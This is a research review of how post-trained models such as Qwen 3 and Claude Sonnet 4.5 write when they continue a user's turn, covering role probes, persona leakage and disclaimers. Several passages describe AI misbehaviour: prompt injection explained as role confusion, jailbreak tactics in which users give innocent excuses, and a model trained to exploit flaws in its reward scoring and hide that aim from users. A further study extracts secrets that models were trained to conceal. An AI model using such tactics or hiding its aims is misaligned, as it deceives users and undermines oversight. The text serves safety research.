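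Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for a direction in Qwen 3.5 9B's activations that represents the user's role. They had the model reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's, and took the difference between the average activations. Adding this direction to the model's activations made its requests shorter and more casual, and raised their score for sounding like a user from 1.5 to 3.8 out of 5. The direction pointed weakly away from most of the assistant-like traits they compared it with, such as being accommodating and cooperative.

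A model can therefore have a usable representation of users even if it seldom writes them well unprompted. In long simulated conversations, activity along the user direction weakened from one turn to the next, which is consistent with the model's tendency to drift back toward writing as the assistant. Adding more of the user direction didn't fully solve the problem, since at high strength simulated students expressed doubt in 57% of their messages, compared with 34% for real students. Jeong and colleagues used everyday tasks and mathematics tutoring, so their results don't show whether the user direction also points away from harmlessness.

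### When a user sounds like the model's reasoning

All of this assumes that the model treats text after a user header as the user's. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested that assumption with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. A probe trained on ordinary conversations could tell roles apart by style rather than by tags, because users tend to ask questions and private reasoning tends to sound like analysis. The researchers therefore wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the tags for each of five roles in turn: system, user, private reasoning, assistant and tool output. Because the words were identical, the probe could learn only the difference that the tags made.

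For each token $t$ with activations $h_t$, the probe gives a probability for every role. Ye and colleagues call the one for private reasoning "CoTness", after chain of thought:

$$\text{CoTness}(t) = P(\text{reasoning} \mid h_t)$$

They applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening with GPT-OSS 20B. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, against 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's replies. When they removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning scored 85% and the probe gave only a 2% probability that it was the user's text, so the writing style had overridden the tag.

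The gardening example is only one conversation, but a broader check on four models gave a similar result. The researchers took user-written text from 200 real conversations and put it inside tool-output tags, and the probes still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from a user. One of the four models was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a close relative of the model in the user-turn trial. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) has since adapted the probes to newer Qwen and Gemma models, though it describes that part as exploratory.

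This may be consistent with the evidence that refusal depends on the assistant's header, because the two results concern different tokens. The probes measure how a model represents the words inside a turn, excluding the tags, while refusal seems to form largely at the template tokens just before an answer. A header could therefore trigger a refusal when it appears but have little influence on how the model represents a paragraph some distance after it.

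The style result has two likely consequences for the user-turn test. A prefill that sounds like a person typing should help keep the model in the user's role, beyond the effect of the header. And if the continuation starts to sound like private reasoning, the model may represent it as its own reasoning, even though the user's turn is still open. The published Qwen transcript shifts in this way before the "user" claims to be merely curious. By then, the "user" may be closer to the assistant thinking about a request than to the person making it, which is one possible cause of the disclaimer.

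Nobody has run role probes on that transcript, and a probe can detect information that a model doesn't use when it picks the next token. Still, probes would be fairly easy to add to a controlled test. Researchers could record the probability of each role at every token of a continuation and check whether reversals and disclaimers appear while the probe still classifies the text as the user's. If they mostly appeared after the classification switched to reasoning, they would be weak evidence that safety training had changed how a model writes users.

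### What harmless users would cost

If a developer trained a model so that the users it writes abandoned every dangerous plan, the model would become less useful for simulating people. Safety testing would suffer most, because a test user has to be able to write the messages that an assistant ought to handle carefully. *SimAI* (2026) simulated psychologically vulnerable users and found assistants giving harmful advice and validating delusions. A simulated user who calmed down after one sentence would have exposed much less of this behavior. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains one model to write requests that a malicious user might send while another learns to respond to them safely.

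*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people, and complained less when things went wrong. These differences affect the assistants that developers train with simulated users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), human participants preferred an assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users over one trained with a role-playing chat model in 57% of comparisons.

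Chat models have particular trouble playing bad characters. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Other models scored how faithful the performances were, giving 5 to a short performance without faults.

| Character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragon | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoist | 2.71 |
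| Villain | 2.62 |

Most of the drop appears once the character is selfish, and making the character an outright villain adds little. The models did worst with deceit and manipulation, often writing crude aggression instead. A simulated attacker with this weakness would make an assistant look safer than it is, because it's easier to refuse someone who announces a violent plan than someone who lies about it. Yi and colleagues blame safety training and point out that some heavily safety-trained models did especially badly. But they didn't compare chat models with the base models they were trained from, and villains may simply be harder to write.

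These performances took place in the assistant's turn. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, the model also writes malicious requests in the assistant's turn, under a system message that describes it as an assistant helping a safety team. Training that affected only the user's turn might not change such uses. If its effects spread to everything the model writes, it would probably make the model worse at playing villains.

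Developers could avoid much of this drawback by using a separate model to simulate users. UserLM-8b comes from a base model and has probably had no safety training, and Naous and colleagues warn that it may produce more toxic language than a chat model. Microsoft released it for research and advises against commercial use without further testing. Developers who relied on a model like this could make the user turns their assistant writes as harmless as they liked, but somebody would still have to maintain a second model meant to write dangerous messages.

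## Safety behaviour outside the assistant's turn in Claude models

Qwen 3 32B mostly continued a user's violent plan, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to keep some of the assistant's preferences when it isn't writing as the assistant. The evidence on Claude comes entirely from Anthropic and consists of one experiment with a base-model control, one observation without a control, and some measurements of the model's activations while it reads a user's message. Outsiders can't easily repeat this work because Anthropic's service doesn't let them leave a user's turn open for the model to complete. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how often Claude steers a dangerous message away from harm when it has to finish the message as the user.

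### The persona selection model

The experiment and the observation both come from Marks and colleagues, who discuss them alongside their view that post-training selects and refines one character, the assistant. They call this theory the persona selection model. Each training example is evidence about what that character is like. In the strictest version, training works roughly like Bayesian updating:

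$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\, P(c \mid x)$$

Here $c$ is a possible character, $x$ is a request and $y$ is the reply that training rewards. As an invented example, suppose a patient shop assistant answers rude customers politely 90% of the time and an impatient shop assistant does so 30% of the time. Training on one polite answer to a rude customer then triples the odds that the assistant is patient.

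The theory can explain why models that learn to slip security holes into code sometimes start to express a wish to harm people. The reason may be that a person who sabotages code is more likely to want to harm others. The wider misbehaviour went away when researchers reworded the training requests to ask for insecure code, which a person could write without having bad intentions.

If post-training only updated the model's beliefs about the assistant, the model should still write users much as its base model did. Marks and colleagues think this view is somewhat too strict, but most of what Claude writes outside conversations fits it. For example, when they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without a chat template, it treated the request as part of a programming notebook's data file and wrote the rest of the file.

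### The coin flip

The coin flip that Nguyen later ran on open-weight models was originally a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the published example, heads means the assistant gets a probability problem about dice, and tails means it has to write a program for poisoning a city's water. Claude continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time, "tails" 1% of the time, and something else 11% of the time.

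Marks and colleagues repeated this with five tasks that Claude had preferred in earlier tests and five that it had rejected. They used all 25 pairs and assigned heads to each task in turn, which makes 50 prompts. The score for each prompt is

$$\frac{P(\text{side with the preferred task})}{P(\text{heads}) + P(\text{tails})}$$

In the dice example this is 0.88/0.89, or about 99%. Across the 50 prompts, Claude gave substantially more probability to the side it preferred. Its base model typically stayed around 50%, which shows that the lean came from post-training. This makes the coin flip much better evidence than a handful of transcripts.

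The experiment does not clearly show whether Claude is avoiding harm in particular or favouring whatever the assistant likes, because all five preferred tasks were harmless and all five rejected ones were seriously harmful. Testing pairs of harmless tasks in which the assistant prefers one to the other would help to distinguish these explanations.

Nguyen provides some evidence that the lean depends on the assistant's own preferences. In six post-trained open-weight models, Nguyen asked the assistant which of two tasks it would rather do. It always chose the harmless one, so Nguyen compared the margins of preference, measured in log-odds. Harmful tasks that the assistant rejected by wider margins tended to produce a stronger lean in the coin flip. The correlation was positive in every model, and 0.62 when Nguyen pooled them. However, there were only ten harmful tasks, and the ones the assistant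 rejected most firmly may simply be the most harmful.

Claude's result isn't unusual. In the largest pair of models Nguyen tested, the post-trained model leaned toward the harmless task almost exactly as much as Claude did in Anthropic's published figures. Nguyen didn't run Claude. If some open-weight models lean as strongly as Claude, the coin-flip result gives little reason to think that Claude's post-training affects what it writes in the user's turn in a way that theirs doesn't.

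### The numbered list

In the other observation, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 much more dangerous text: a heading for instructions on making a biological weapon, a first step, and the number of the second step. They report that Claude "always immediately changes the topic" and never adds another instruction.

This is impressive because the text stops exactly where the next step belongs. The Qwen prefill also stopped where the grammar called for a step, and Qwen wrote one.

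But the model was continuing a document rather than a prefilled user turn, because the list had no chat template, role headers or user. The post doesn't give the number of samples, so "always" could mean ten or ten thousand. It also doesn't report what the base model did with the same list. A base model might sometimes change the subject too, since a web page that starts this way may well be a news story or a joke.

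The next item on the list would also be usable information, whereas Qwen mostly wrote questions. A model could refuse to write the list but still ask for it when writing as the user. Marks and colleagues say more generally that post-trained models strongly resist writing certain kinds of extremely harmful content outside the assistant's turn, but the list is their only example, and they don't report how often models resist in the user's turn.

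### Three readings

Marks and colleagues offer three explanations for these results but don't choose between them. They say their observations give little evidence either way.

One possible explanation is that the model itself has acquired preferences that mirror the assistant's. This fits the popular picture of a language model as a shoggoth, an alien creature from horror fiction, that has its own goals and wears the assistant as a mask. A second is that the model has learned to predict stories in which events go the way the assistant would like, without any character arranging it. A third is persona leakage, where post-training makes the assistant's traits more likely in everything the model writes, or perhaps in every character.

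Persona leakage is a slightly awkward explanation of the coin flip, because a kinder user is no more likely to throw heads. Leakage would have to produce a user who misreports the coin, or affect the text other than through the user's character. The story explanation fits more easily, because a coin that lands conveniently is a common plot device.

The numbered list is also hard to explain by leakage into characters, because the list has hardly any characters. We might expect a conscientious person writing the document to say why they had stopped. An abrupt change of subject looks more like avoidance of the content itself.

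The three explanations predict somewhat different continuations of a user's turn that starts with a violent plan. Leakage should produce users who have second thoughts. A taste for agreeable stories could produce those too, along with users whose plan fails or who get caught. If the model itself wants to avoid the harm, the continuation could be anything that ends the dangerous text, including a change of subject or a message that just stops. Nobody has published a set of Claude continuations that could be sorted this way, and the categories would overlap.

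Dumas, commenting on the post, suggests that Claude's persona steers the text toward the outcome it prefers, even outside its own turn. Dumas compares this to anecdotes about base models writing stories in which a character writes in a magic book that is supposed to control the plot. The character's words do influence what happens next, because they become part of the text that the model continues. In the coin flip, however, the assistant hasn't written anything yet, so any influence must come from the weights. The question is still how post-training changed them.

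Nguyen suggests two experiments that would help show whether the lean is a preference of the assistant or of the whole model. The first would rewrite the coin flip so that other people do the tasks, to test whether the lean appears only when the assistant is involved. The second would train several models to have different characters and check whether the lean changes to match each character's tastes. Nguyen also found that the lean builds up late in the network, but either kind of preference could produce that pattern.

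### What Claude represents while it reads

Post-training also seems to change how Claude processes a message that somebody else has written. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this with a method they call the Jacobian lens. It turns an activation into a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated

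$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one. The average runs over tokens in a thousand ordinary texts. Multiplying a new activation by $J_\ell$ estimates its effect on the last layer, and the model's usual output step then converts this into scores for words.

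In one example, a user reports taking Tylenol and says the pain has gone. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is normal, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens in the middle of the remark about pain, before the user had asked for anything. In the post-trained model, the top words included "safe" for the normal dose and "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. In the base model, they were words like "pain" and "feels" for both doses. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the warning words appeared in the base model only when it began to write its reply.

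The researchers found the same pattern in three small sets of prompts. In one set of nine prompts, the user mentioned a death in passing while asking about something practical, such as how to preserve a relative's letters. Both models wrote sympathetic replies, but words like "sorry" and "grief" ranked higher in the post-trained model while it was still reading the message. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that because a post-trained model no longer needs to predict the user's tokens, it uses the spare capacity at those tokens to prepare the assistant's response.

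Claude can therefore detect danger before the assistant's header appears, even though much of the evidence from open-weight models links refusal to that header. But Claude was reading the user's words here. The lens shows what the model is inclined to say at some point, and that could easily be in the assistant's reply. If Claude were writing the user's message, the same warning might be present without affecting the next word.

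Another experiment in the same research shows that an internal objection can have little effect. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, then prefilled its answer with the option it had usually rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens right after the prefill, much more than in the base model or after a prefill that matched Claude's preference. Yet Claude argued for the prefilled option in 88% of cases and ended its turn in 11%. In the one remaining case it backtracked, but only to say that it had no preferences.

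When the prefill instead stated a factual error or attributed an obviously wrong preference to another person, Claude argued for the prefilled option only 3% of the time and corrected itself or stopped in nearly every other case. So an objection in the activations can produce a reversal, but this seems to depend on what the objection is about. Anthropic hasn't reported the same measurement for a dangerous user message that Claude has to finish.

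The lens also showed signs that Claude distinguishes its default character from others. When a system message told Claude to play one of 40 characters, such as a demon or a poet, the words "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked highly at the start of the assistant's turn, though Claude didn't necessarily write a disclaimer. The words didn't rank highly when the system message identified the assistant as Claude, and they never did in the base model on the same transcripts.

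### Harmlessness and the assistant's character

If harmlessness is mainly a trait of the assistant character, it should weaken as a model moves away from that character. *The Assistant Axis*, which Anthropic staff co-wrote, tested this on three open-weight models, including Qwen 3 32B.

The researchers had each model answer questions as 275 different characters and as its normal self. They subtracted the average activation for the characters from the average for the normal assistant and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. When told to play a harmful character, the models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kind of question without a character. Pushing the activations toward the assistant's end of the axis made harmful answers less common.

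A gentler method changes an activation only if it strays too far from the assistant:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

Here $v$ is the axis and $\tau$ is the lowest value allowed along it. The formula raises activations below $\tau$ to $\tau$ and leaves the rest unchanged. On Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and other abilities.

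Distance from the assistant doesn't by itself make a character dangerous. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The researchers conclude that post-training steers a model toward the assistant but "only loosely tethers" it there.

These experiments all used the assistant's turn, so they don't show where a model falls on the axis when it writes as a user. That would be easy to check on Qwen 3 32B, because the researchers published their code. One could also apply the same limit while Qwen finishes a dangerous user message. If reversals then became common, the missing assistant character would explain well why they were rare before. The limit might instead make Qwen answer the user, so the test would have to count role switches separately.

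### Secrets in the user's turn

Researchers have also trained traits other than harmlessness into an assistant and then looked for them elsewhere. For an earlier audit, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this aim from users. Teams of auditors then tried to find out what the model was hiding. When Gurnee and colleagues applied their lens to this model, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's replies, even to simple arithmetic questions. It showed neither word for a version without the hidden aim.

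Sampling the user's turn is another way to look for such secrets, because a model that has learned not to reveal something as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as someone else. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tried this on models that were hiding, for instance, a secret word or what they knew about the user's gender. The researchers wrote an assistant message that alluded to the secret, then the start of a user message that guessed at it, and had the model finish the guess. How well this worked depended heavily on the wording of both messages.

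Where the method works, it relies on the assistant's secrecy not carrying over to the user. The coin flip shows a preference that does carry over. These findings are compatible because a user who guesses a word has no reason to keep it secret. Harmlessness could carry over or not, so it would be a mistake to treat persona leakage as a single quantity that is high in Claude and low in Qwen.

### Why Claude and Qwen 3 might differ

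The results that seem to separate the two models come from quite different tests.

| Test | Model | What the model was doing | Base-model comparison | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent plan | Qwen 3 32B | Writing as the user | No | Not reported |
| Coin flip | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Writing as the user | Yes | 50 |
| Numbered list | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Continuing a document | No | One published |
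| Tylenol dose | Claude | Reading the user's message | Yes | Two doses, plus small sets |

The difference between the tests could explain much of the gap, since a preference that decides a coin flip may have little effect on a violent plan. Claude's published example, though, has odds of 88 to 1 in favour of heads. If the preference raised a user's odds of reversing by the same factor, a 5% reversal rate would become about 82%, compared with 17% for the weaker preference in Qwen 2.5 32B. That would be easy to notice in even a few transcripts. But this estimate treats one striking example as typical and assumes that a preference about coins would be as effective against a violent plan, so it is more a reason to run the test on Claude than a forecast.

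Claude may also have had more post-training, or more of the kind that spreads beyond the assistant's turn. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how confident models are when they predict what comes next in their own text and in other models' text. Post-trained models were more confident on their own text, which suggests that they recognise it in some sense. In OLMo 3 32B, this effect first appeared after training on example answers, and only in the assistant's turn. After the model trained on preferences between answers, the effect also appeared in the user's turn and in text with no template. Reinforcement learning then strengthened it, mostly outside the assistant's turn.

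Nguyen's coin-flip lean appeared at the same preference stage in a closely related model. So at least two traits that developers train only in the assistant can spread to the user's turn during post-training. The recognition effect also grew with model size, from almost nothing at about 2 billion parameters to a clear difference at about 70 billion. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's size, but Sonnet 4.5 is probably much larger than Qwen 3 32B. However, neither trait is a refusal to continue dangerous text, and the developers of both models keep many training details private.

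The content of the training data could matter as much as the amount of training. Marks and colleagues recommend training on stories and other documents in which AI systems behave well, and say that Anthropic has done this in past work. Such documents don't have to be conversations, and a developer would normally train on every word in them. They could therefore affect what a model writes in any role, including the user's, more directly than corrections to the assistant's replies do. Marks and colleagues don't say whether Sonnet 4.5 had this training.

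A block on extreme content would explain the numbered list well. Marks and colleagues describe how a model trained never to write sexual content might end up with something like a filter on everything it writes, whichever character is speaking. Training a model not to help with biological weapons could have the same effect. Such a filter should depend on the subject, not the role. Claude would then stop writing a weapons recipe in a user's turn too, but might continue a user's plan for an ordinary burglary. The filter wouldn't explain the coin flip, since "tails" is a harmless word.

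Anyone with suitable hardware can run the tests used on Claude on Qwen 3 32B. The coin flip needs only the probabilities of the next few tokens for each prompt, and the numbered list needs a few hundred short samples. If Qwen 3 also favoured the harmless task and dropped the list, the apparent gap between the models would come mostly from the choice of test. If it did neither, training would be the more likely cause. If it dropped the list but still continued the violent plan, that would suggest a block triggered by certain subjects rather than by a user's bad intentions.

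## Why a disclaimer might appear in the user's voice

When Qwen 3 32B continued a violent plan as the user, it sometimes added that the user was only curious. The simplest explanation for such disclaimers in general is that people make these excuses themselves, so a model that predicts people well should write them too, though they could also come from safety training. In the one published transcript, the more likely cause is that the style of Qwen's private reasoning carried over into the user's message. Both judgements are tentative because nobody has counted how often Qwen 3 32B or its base model writes these disclaimers.

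There are at least five possible explanations, and several could be true at once.

| Explanation | Disclaimers from the base model | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate prediction of real users | About as common as in real messages | The base model hardly ever writes them |
| Persona leakage | Rare | The base and post-trained models write equally many |
| Spillover of reasoning style | Rare | A sibling without reasoning training writes just as many |
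| Anticipation of the reply | Rare | Changing what the assistant may answer makes no difference |
| Chance and selective reporting | No clear prediction | A fresh run with fixed rules finds plenty |

### Accurate prediction

People who want a chatbot's help with something it might refuse often give an innocent reason. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) lists this as a category of jailbreak tactic, covering requests that claim to be for education, curiosity or fun. A model trained on such messages could reproduce the excuses even if it had no safety training.

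*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) looked for jailbreak tactics in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two large public collections of chatbot conversations. The researchers took single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, sent the users' messages to a lightly safety-trained model, and kept the roughly 16,850 messages that drew a harmful reply. GPT-4 then found about six tactics per message, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 distinct kinds. One was to put a content warning or disclaimer before the harmful content. This shows that real users do mix disclaimers with dangerous requests, though the tactic isn't quite the same as denying bad intent.

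These messages can't tell us how common excuses are, because the filter kept only messages that worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of dangerous messages contain an excuse, and that the model complies with 60% of those and 20% of the rest. The share of excuses among the messages that pass the filter is then

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.60}{0.10 \times 0.60 + 0.90 \times 0.20} = 25\%$$

Treating the filtered collection as typical would overestimate the rate by a factor of 2.5. Labelling the flagged messages before applying the filter would give a better figure and take little work.

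Base models seem good enough at predicting users to pick up a habit like this. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models with their post-trained versions, including Qwen3-14B, a smaller relative of the model in the trial. For each of 1,024 conversations from each chatbot collection, they had every model write the user's last message eight times. They compared the results with real users' messages using MAUVE, which measures how closely two collections of text match, where 1 means indistinguishable. The base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97.

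The score of 0.95 makes it reasonable to expect realistic excuses from a base model, but somebody would have to check. Most people ask chatbots about ordinary things, so a base model could get dangerous messages badly wrong and still score that high.

In the Qwen transcript, the excuse comes after the user has announced a plan to kill people, which fits rather poorly with the idea that the model is accurately predicting what a user would write. An excuse is meant to make a request look acceptable, so it makes most sense from someone who hasn't admitted to anything. Some real users would pass the announcement off as a joke, but saying you want to hurt people and then claiming to be merely curious is a strange way to ask for help. If base models are predicting real excuses, they should write more of them after a neutral question about a dangerous subject than after an admission of harmful intent.

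Base models are also an imperfect control. Marks and colleagues point out that pre-training data includes information about earlier AI assistants. A recent base model may therefore have picked up some of an assistant's habits before its own post-training.

### Persona leakage

If post-training makes the assistant's traits more likely in everything the model writes, the model might write a would-be bomber as someone less dangerous. The coin-flip experiments show that an assistant's preferences can affect the words the model writes for a user. For this to explain the disclaimers, post-training would also have to make the users the model portrays milder.

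There is fair evidence that post-trained models are too nice when they write as users. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, had models predict what 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou would do, including what they would say to customer service. The simulated users were unrealistically positive and polite, and the models had trouble imitating dissatisfied customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* also describes simulated customers as uniformly polite and less accusatory than real ones. Chen and colleagues blame alignment training, but politeness alone doesn't show which part of training caused it.

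Kang and colleagues provide a better comparison because they tested matched pairs of base and post-trained models. The post-trained models wrote messages that were much less like real users' messages than the base models did, though the size of the difference varied. However, they instructed the post-trained models to simulate a user, while the base models just continued the dialogue, so some of the difference may come from the instructions.

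The clearest evidence on training stages comes from a study of fictional role-play. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) had models act out scenes with three characters and used GPT-4o to score the performances. They tested OLMo 3.1 32B before and after its developers trained it on preferences between answers. The table shows how closely it followed the characters' profiles in scenes with mostly moral or mostly immoral characters.

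| Training stage | Mostly moral | Mostly immoral |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| After preference training | 16.7 | 7.0 |

The model got slightly better at writing good characters and much worse at writing bad ones. Nguyen's coin-flip lean appeared at the same stage in the closely related OLMo 3. Jun and colleagues note that immoral characters may be harder to write anyway, but that wouldn't explain why the gap between the two widened.

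As the number of immoral characters rose, several models' portrayals of the characters' goals and moral values worsened most, while their portrayals of traits such as extraversion worsened relatively little. The Qwen disclaimer similarly changes the user's motive from killing to curiosity but keeps the subject the same.

Post-training doesn't seem to erase the ability to write the original motive. Jun and colleagues ran two of their models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral Small, on two versions of each character profile, one complete and one with the immoral parts removed. They then exaggerated the difference between the two predictions:

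$$\tilde{z} = z_{\text{full}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{full}} - z_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $z$ is the model's score for a possible next token under each profile, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the exaggeration. With $\alpha = 1$, Qwen3-8B's fidelity in the mostly immoral scenes rose from 6.4 to 14.4 without retraining. The model evidently contained more information about how these characters should behave than it normally used.

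Not all villain studies suggest that a model would add disclaimers, though. The models Yi and colleagues tested were bad at deceit and often replaced it with open aggression. In one example, two manipulative rulers who should have been sparring politely ended up shouting insults and threats. A user who confesses to a bomb plot and then claims to be curious is probably lying, and a model that is bad at writing liars should write fewer such claims. Leakage works better as an explanation if the disclaimer is sincere, meaning that the model has started writing a user who doesn't want to hurt anyone.

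It can also be hard to tell leakage from a good prediction. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on nearly 24,000 dilemmas in which the values of an assigned role conflicted with ethical norms. Twelve of the models took the role's side less than half the time. Qwen3-30B-A3B did so in 38% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 13%. But many of the roles were ordinary jobs, such as a trade compliance officer who must decide whether to report a minor problem that would delay an urgent shipment. Plenty of real compliance officers would report it. Without knowing how many, we can't say how much of the models' preference for the ethical option is a bias.

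*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on stories about human characters can transfer the characters' traits to the assistant. This suggests that models represent human characters and the assistant in overlapping ways, which would also make it easier for the assistant's traits to appear when a model writes as the user.

Leakage should also affect fiction that has nothing to do with chatbots. To test this, researchers could give a base model and its post-trained version the start of a villain's letter, without a chat template, and count how often the villain claims to mean no harm in each model's continuation. The existing villain studies don't settle this because their models wrote as an assistant playing a part.

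### Spillover of reasoning style

Qwen 3 writes private reasoning before it answers, often starting with "Okay" and sometimes adding "Hmm". In the trial, the researcher saw this style persistently in the user's turn, without any marker to open a reasoning section, but described the tendency to add disclaimers as weak.

The style could produce disclaimers fairly directly. An assistant's reasoning about a dangerous request would naturally include a guess at the person's motive, and curiosity is an obvious, charitable one. If the same reasoning starts in the user's turn, where "I" means the user, that guess becomes the user's own claim to be curious. The published transcript fits this explanation, since the user begins thinking aloud before claiming to be curious. Role-probe experiments also suggest that a model's representation of who is speaking can depend more on a passage's style than on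 its tags.

The model may just have a habit of thinking aloud that carries over into the user's turn. This is related to leakage, because the style comes from the assistant, but the model needn't have become averse to harm when it writes as the user. If this explanation is right, the users it writes should also hesitate and second-guess themselves about harmless topics such as baking bread.

Reasoning doesn't seem to make characters much nicer in general. Yi and colleagues tested seven models with and without reasoning, and their average score for playing villains was 2.57 with it and 2.59 without. But the models in that experiment reasoned before they began the performance, so the result is only weak evidence about what happens when reasoning appears in a character's own words.

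Qwen3-Next comes in Instruct and Thinking versions, so it would be convenient for testing whether reasoning style explains the disclaimers. If both versions wrote disclaimers equally often in the user's voice, reasoning style would look like a poor explanation. A difference would be weaker evidence, because the versions may also differ in other ways, including their safety training.

A cleaner test would use a single model. Researchers could prevent Qwen 3 32B from starting sentences with its usual reasoning phrases while it writes as the user, then measure how often disclaimers appear. If they became much rarer, the reasoning style would probably be responsible for many of them. As a control, researchers could block equally common openings unrelated to reasoning.

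### Anticipation of the reply

The model might also steer the user's message towards a request that the assistant could answer. Experiments on Claude suggest that a post-trained model starts preparing its response while still processing the user's message. When such a model writes the message itself, it may favour wording that the assistant can respond to helpfully.

This wouldn't necessarily require planning. Some developers train on the user's words as well as the assistant's, and they might discard conversations that ended in a refusal, leaving only users whose requests got answers. If excuses help people get answers, they would be more common in the remaining data, just as they are in the filtered jailbreak collection. A model that predicted these users accurately would then write more excuses than users typically do.

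Simulated users tend to make an assistant's job easier. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, they volunteered all the relevant information at the start and cooperated when the assistant made mistakes. Assistants completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

Kang and colleagues saw something similar in conversations about planning a trip, where each user had a private list of preferences. Real users mentioned an average of 0.9 preferences per message, users written by base models mentioned 0.9 to 1.2, and users written by post-trained models mentioned 2.8 to 6.6. In one conversation, the assistant began by asking how the user was. The real user and the base model only said they were fine, while the post-trained model immediately asked for places with outdoor seating.

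That helps the assistant, but it may happen only because post-trained models tend to use everything in their instructions. Neither study is about dangerous requests. The Qwen transcript only partly fits the explanation that the model was steering towards an acceptable request. The user's plan turns into a request for help, which gives the assistant something to answer, but a safe assistant would still refuse most of the questions after the disclaimer.

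Removing the assistant altogether wouldn't be a good test. If the same plan appeared in a diary, for example, an anticipating model should stop making excuses, but so should an accurate predictor, because people have little reason to make excuses in a diary.

Changing the system message would work better, since real users normally can't see it. Suppose the bookshop chatbot's system message lets it reveal the ending of a novel only to customers who have finished the book. A researcher starts the user's turn with a question about who the murderer is and has the model write the rest. Real customers don't know the rule, so adding it shouldn't change a good prediction of what they write. If the users written by the model start mentioning that they have finished the book once the rule is added, the model is probably adapting the request to the assistant. It might also just be repeating words from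 the system message, so a control message should mention finished books without making them a condition.

For dangerous requests, the researcher could vary whether the system message lets the assistant discuss the subject with people who are merely curious. If disclaimers appear because the model anticipates the assistant's response, the user it writes should claim to be curious more often when the system message allows such discussion.

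### Chance and selective reporting

Even a very rare disclaimer is easy to find if someone reads enough transcripts. If 3% of continuations contain one, a researcher who reads 40 has a 70% chance of seeing at least one:

$$1 - 0.97^{40} \approx 0.70$$

The researcher would probably also remember a disclaimer because it is more interesting than another harmful continuation. Without counts, we can't tell whether the "weak tendency" is a real pattern or a couple of memorable examples. Selection could make an unusual continuation look typical, but it can't explain why the model wrote the disclaimer.

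Disclaimers may also appear simply because people say they are "just curious" about all sorts of things. A count of disclaimers after dangerous prefills therefore needs a matching count after harmless ones. If Qwen writes "just curious" as often in user turns about baking bread as in those about explosives, the phrase probably has nothing to do with danger. Researchers should decide what counts as a disclaimer before sampling, then publish every continuation or at least every count.

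### What a count could settle

Suppose accurate prediction implies that a base model writes disclaimers in 10% of continuations, while leakage implies only 2%. A researcher draws 100 continuations from the base model and finds 8 disclaimers. All these numbers are invented. If the continuations are independent, the probability of this result under a rate $p$ is

$$\binom{100}{8} p^8 (1-p)^{92}$$

The first factor is the same for both explanations, so it cancels when we compare them:

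$$\left(\frac{0.10}{0.02}\right)^8 \left(\frac{0.90}{0.98}\right)^{92} \approx 390{,}625 \times 0.000396 \approx 155$$

The result favours accurate prediction over leakage by about 155 to 1. Each disclaimer multiplies those odds by 5, and each continuation without one reduces them by about 8%. Five disclaimers would have left the two explanations about even, and four would have favoured leakage by nearly 6 to 1.

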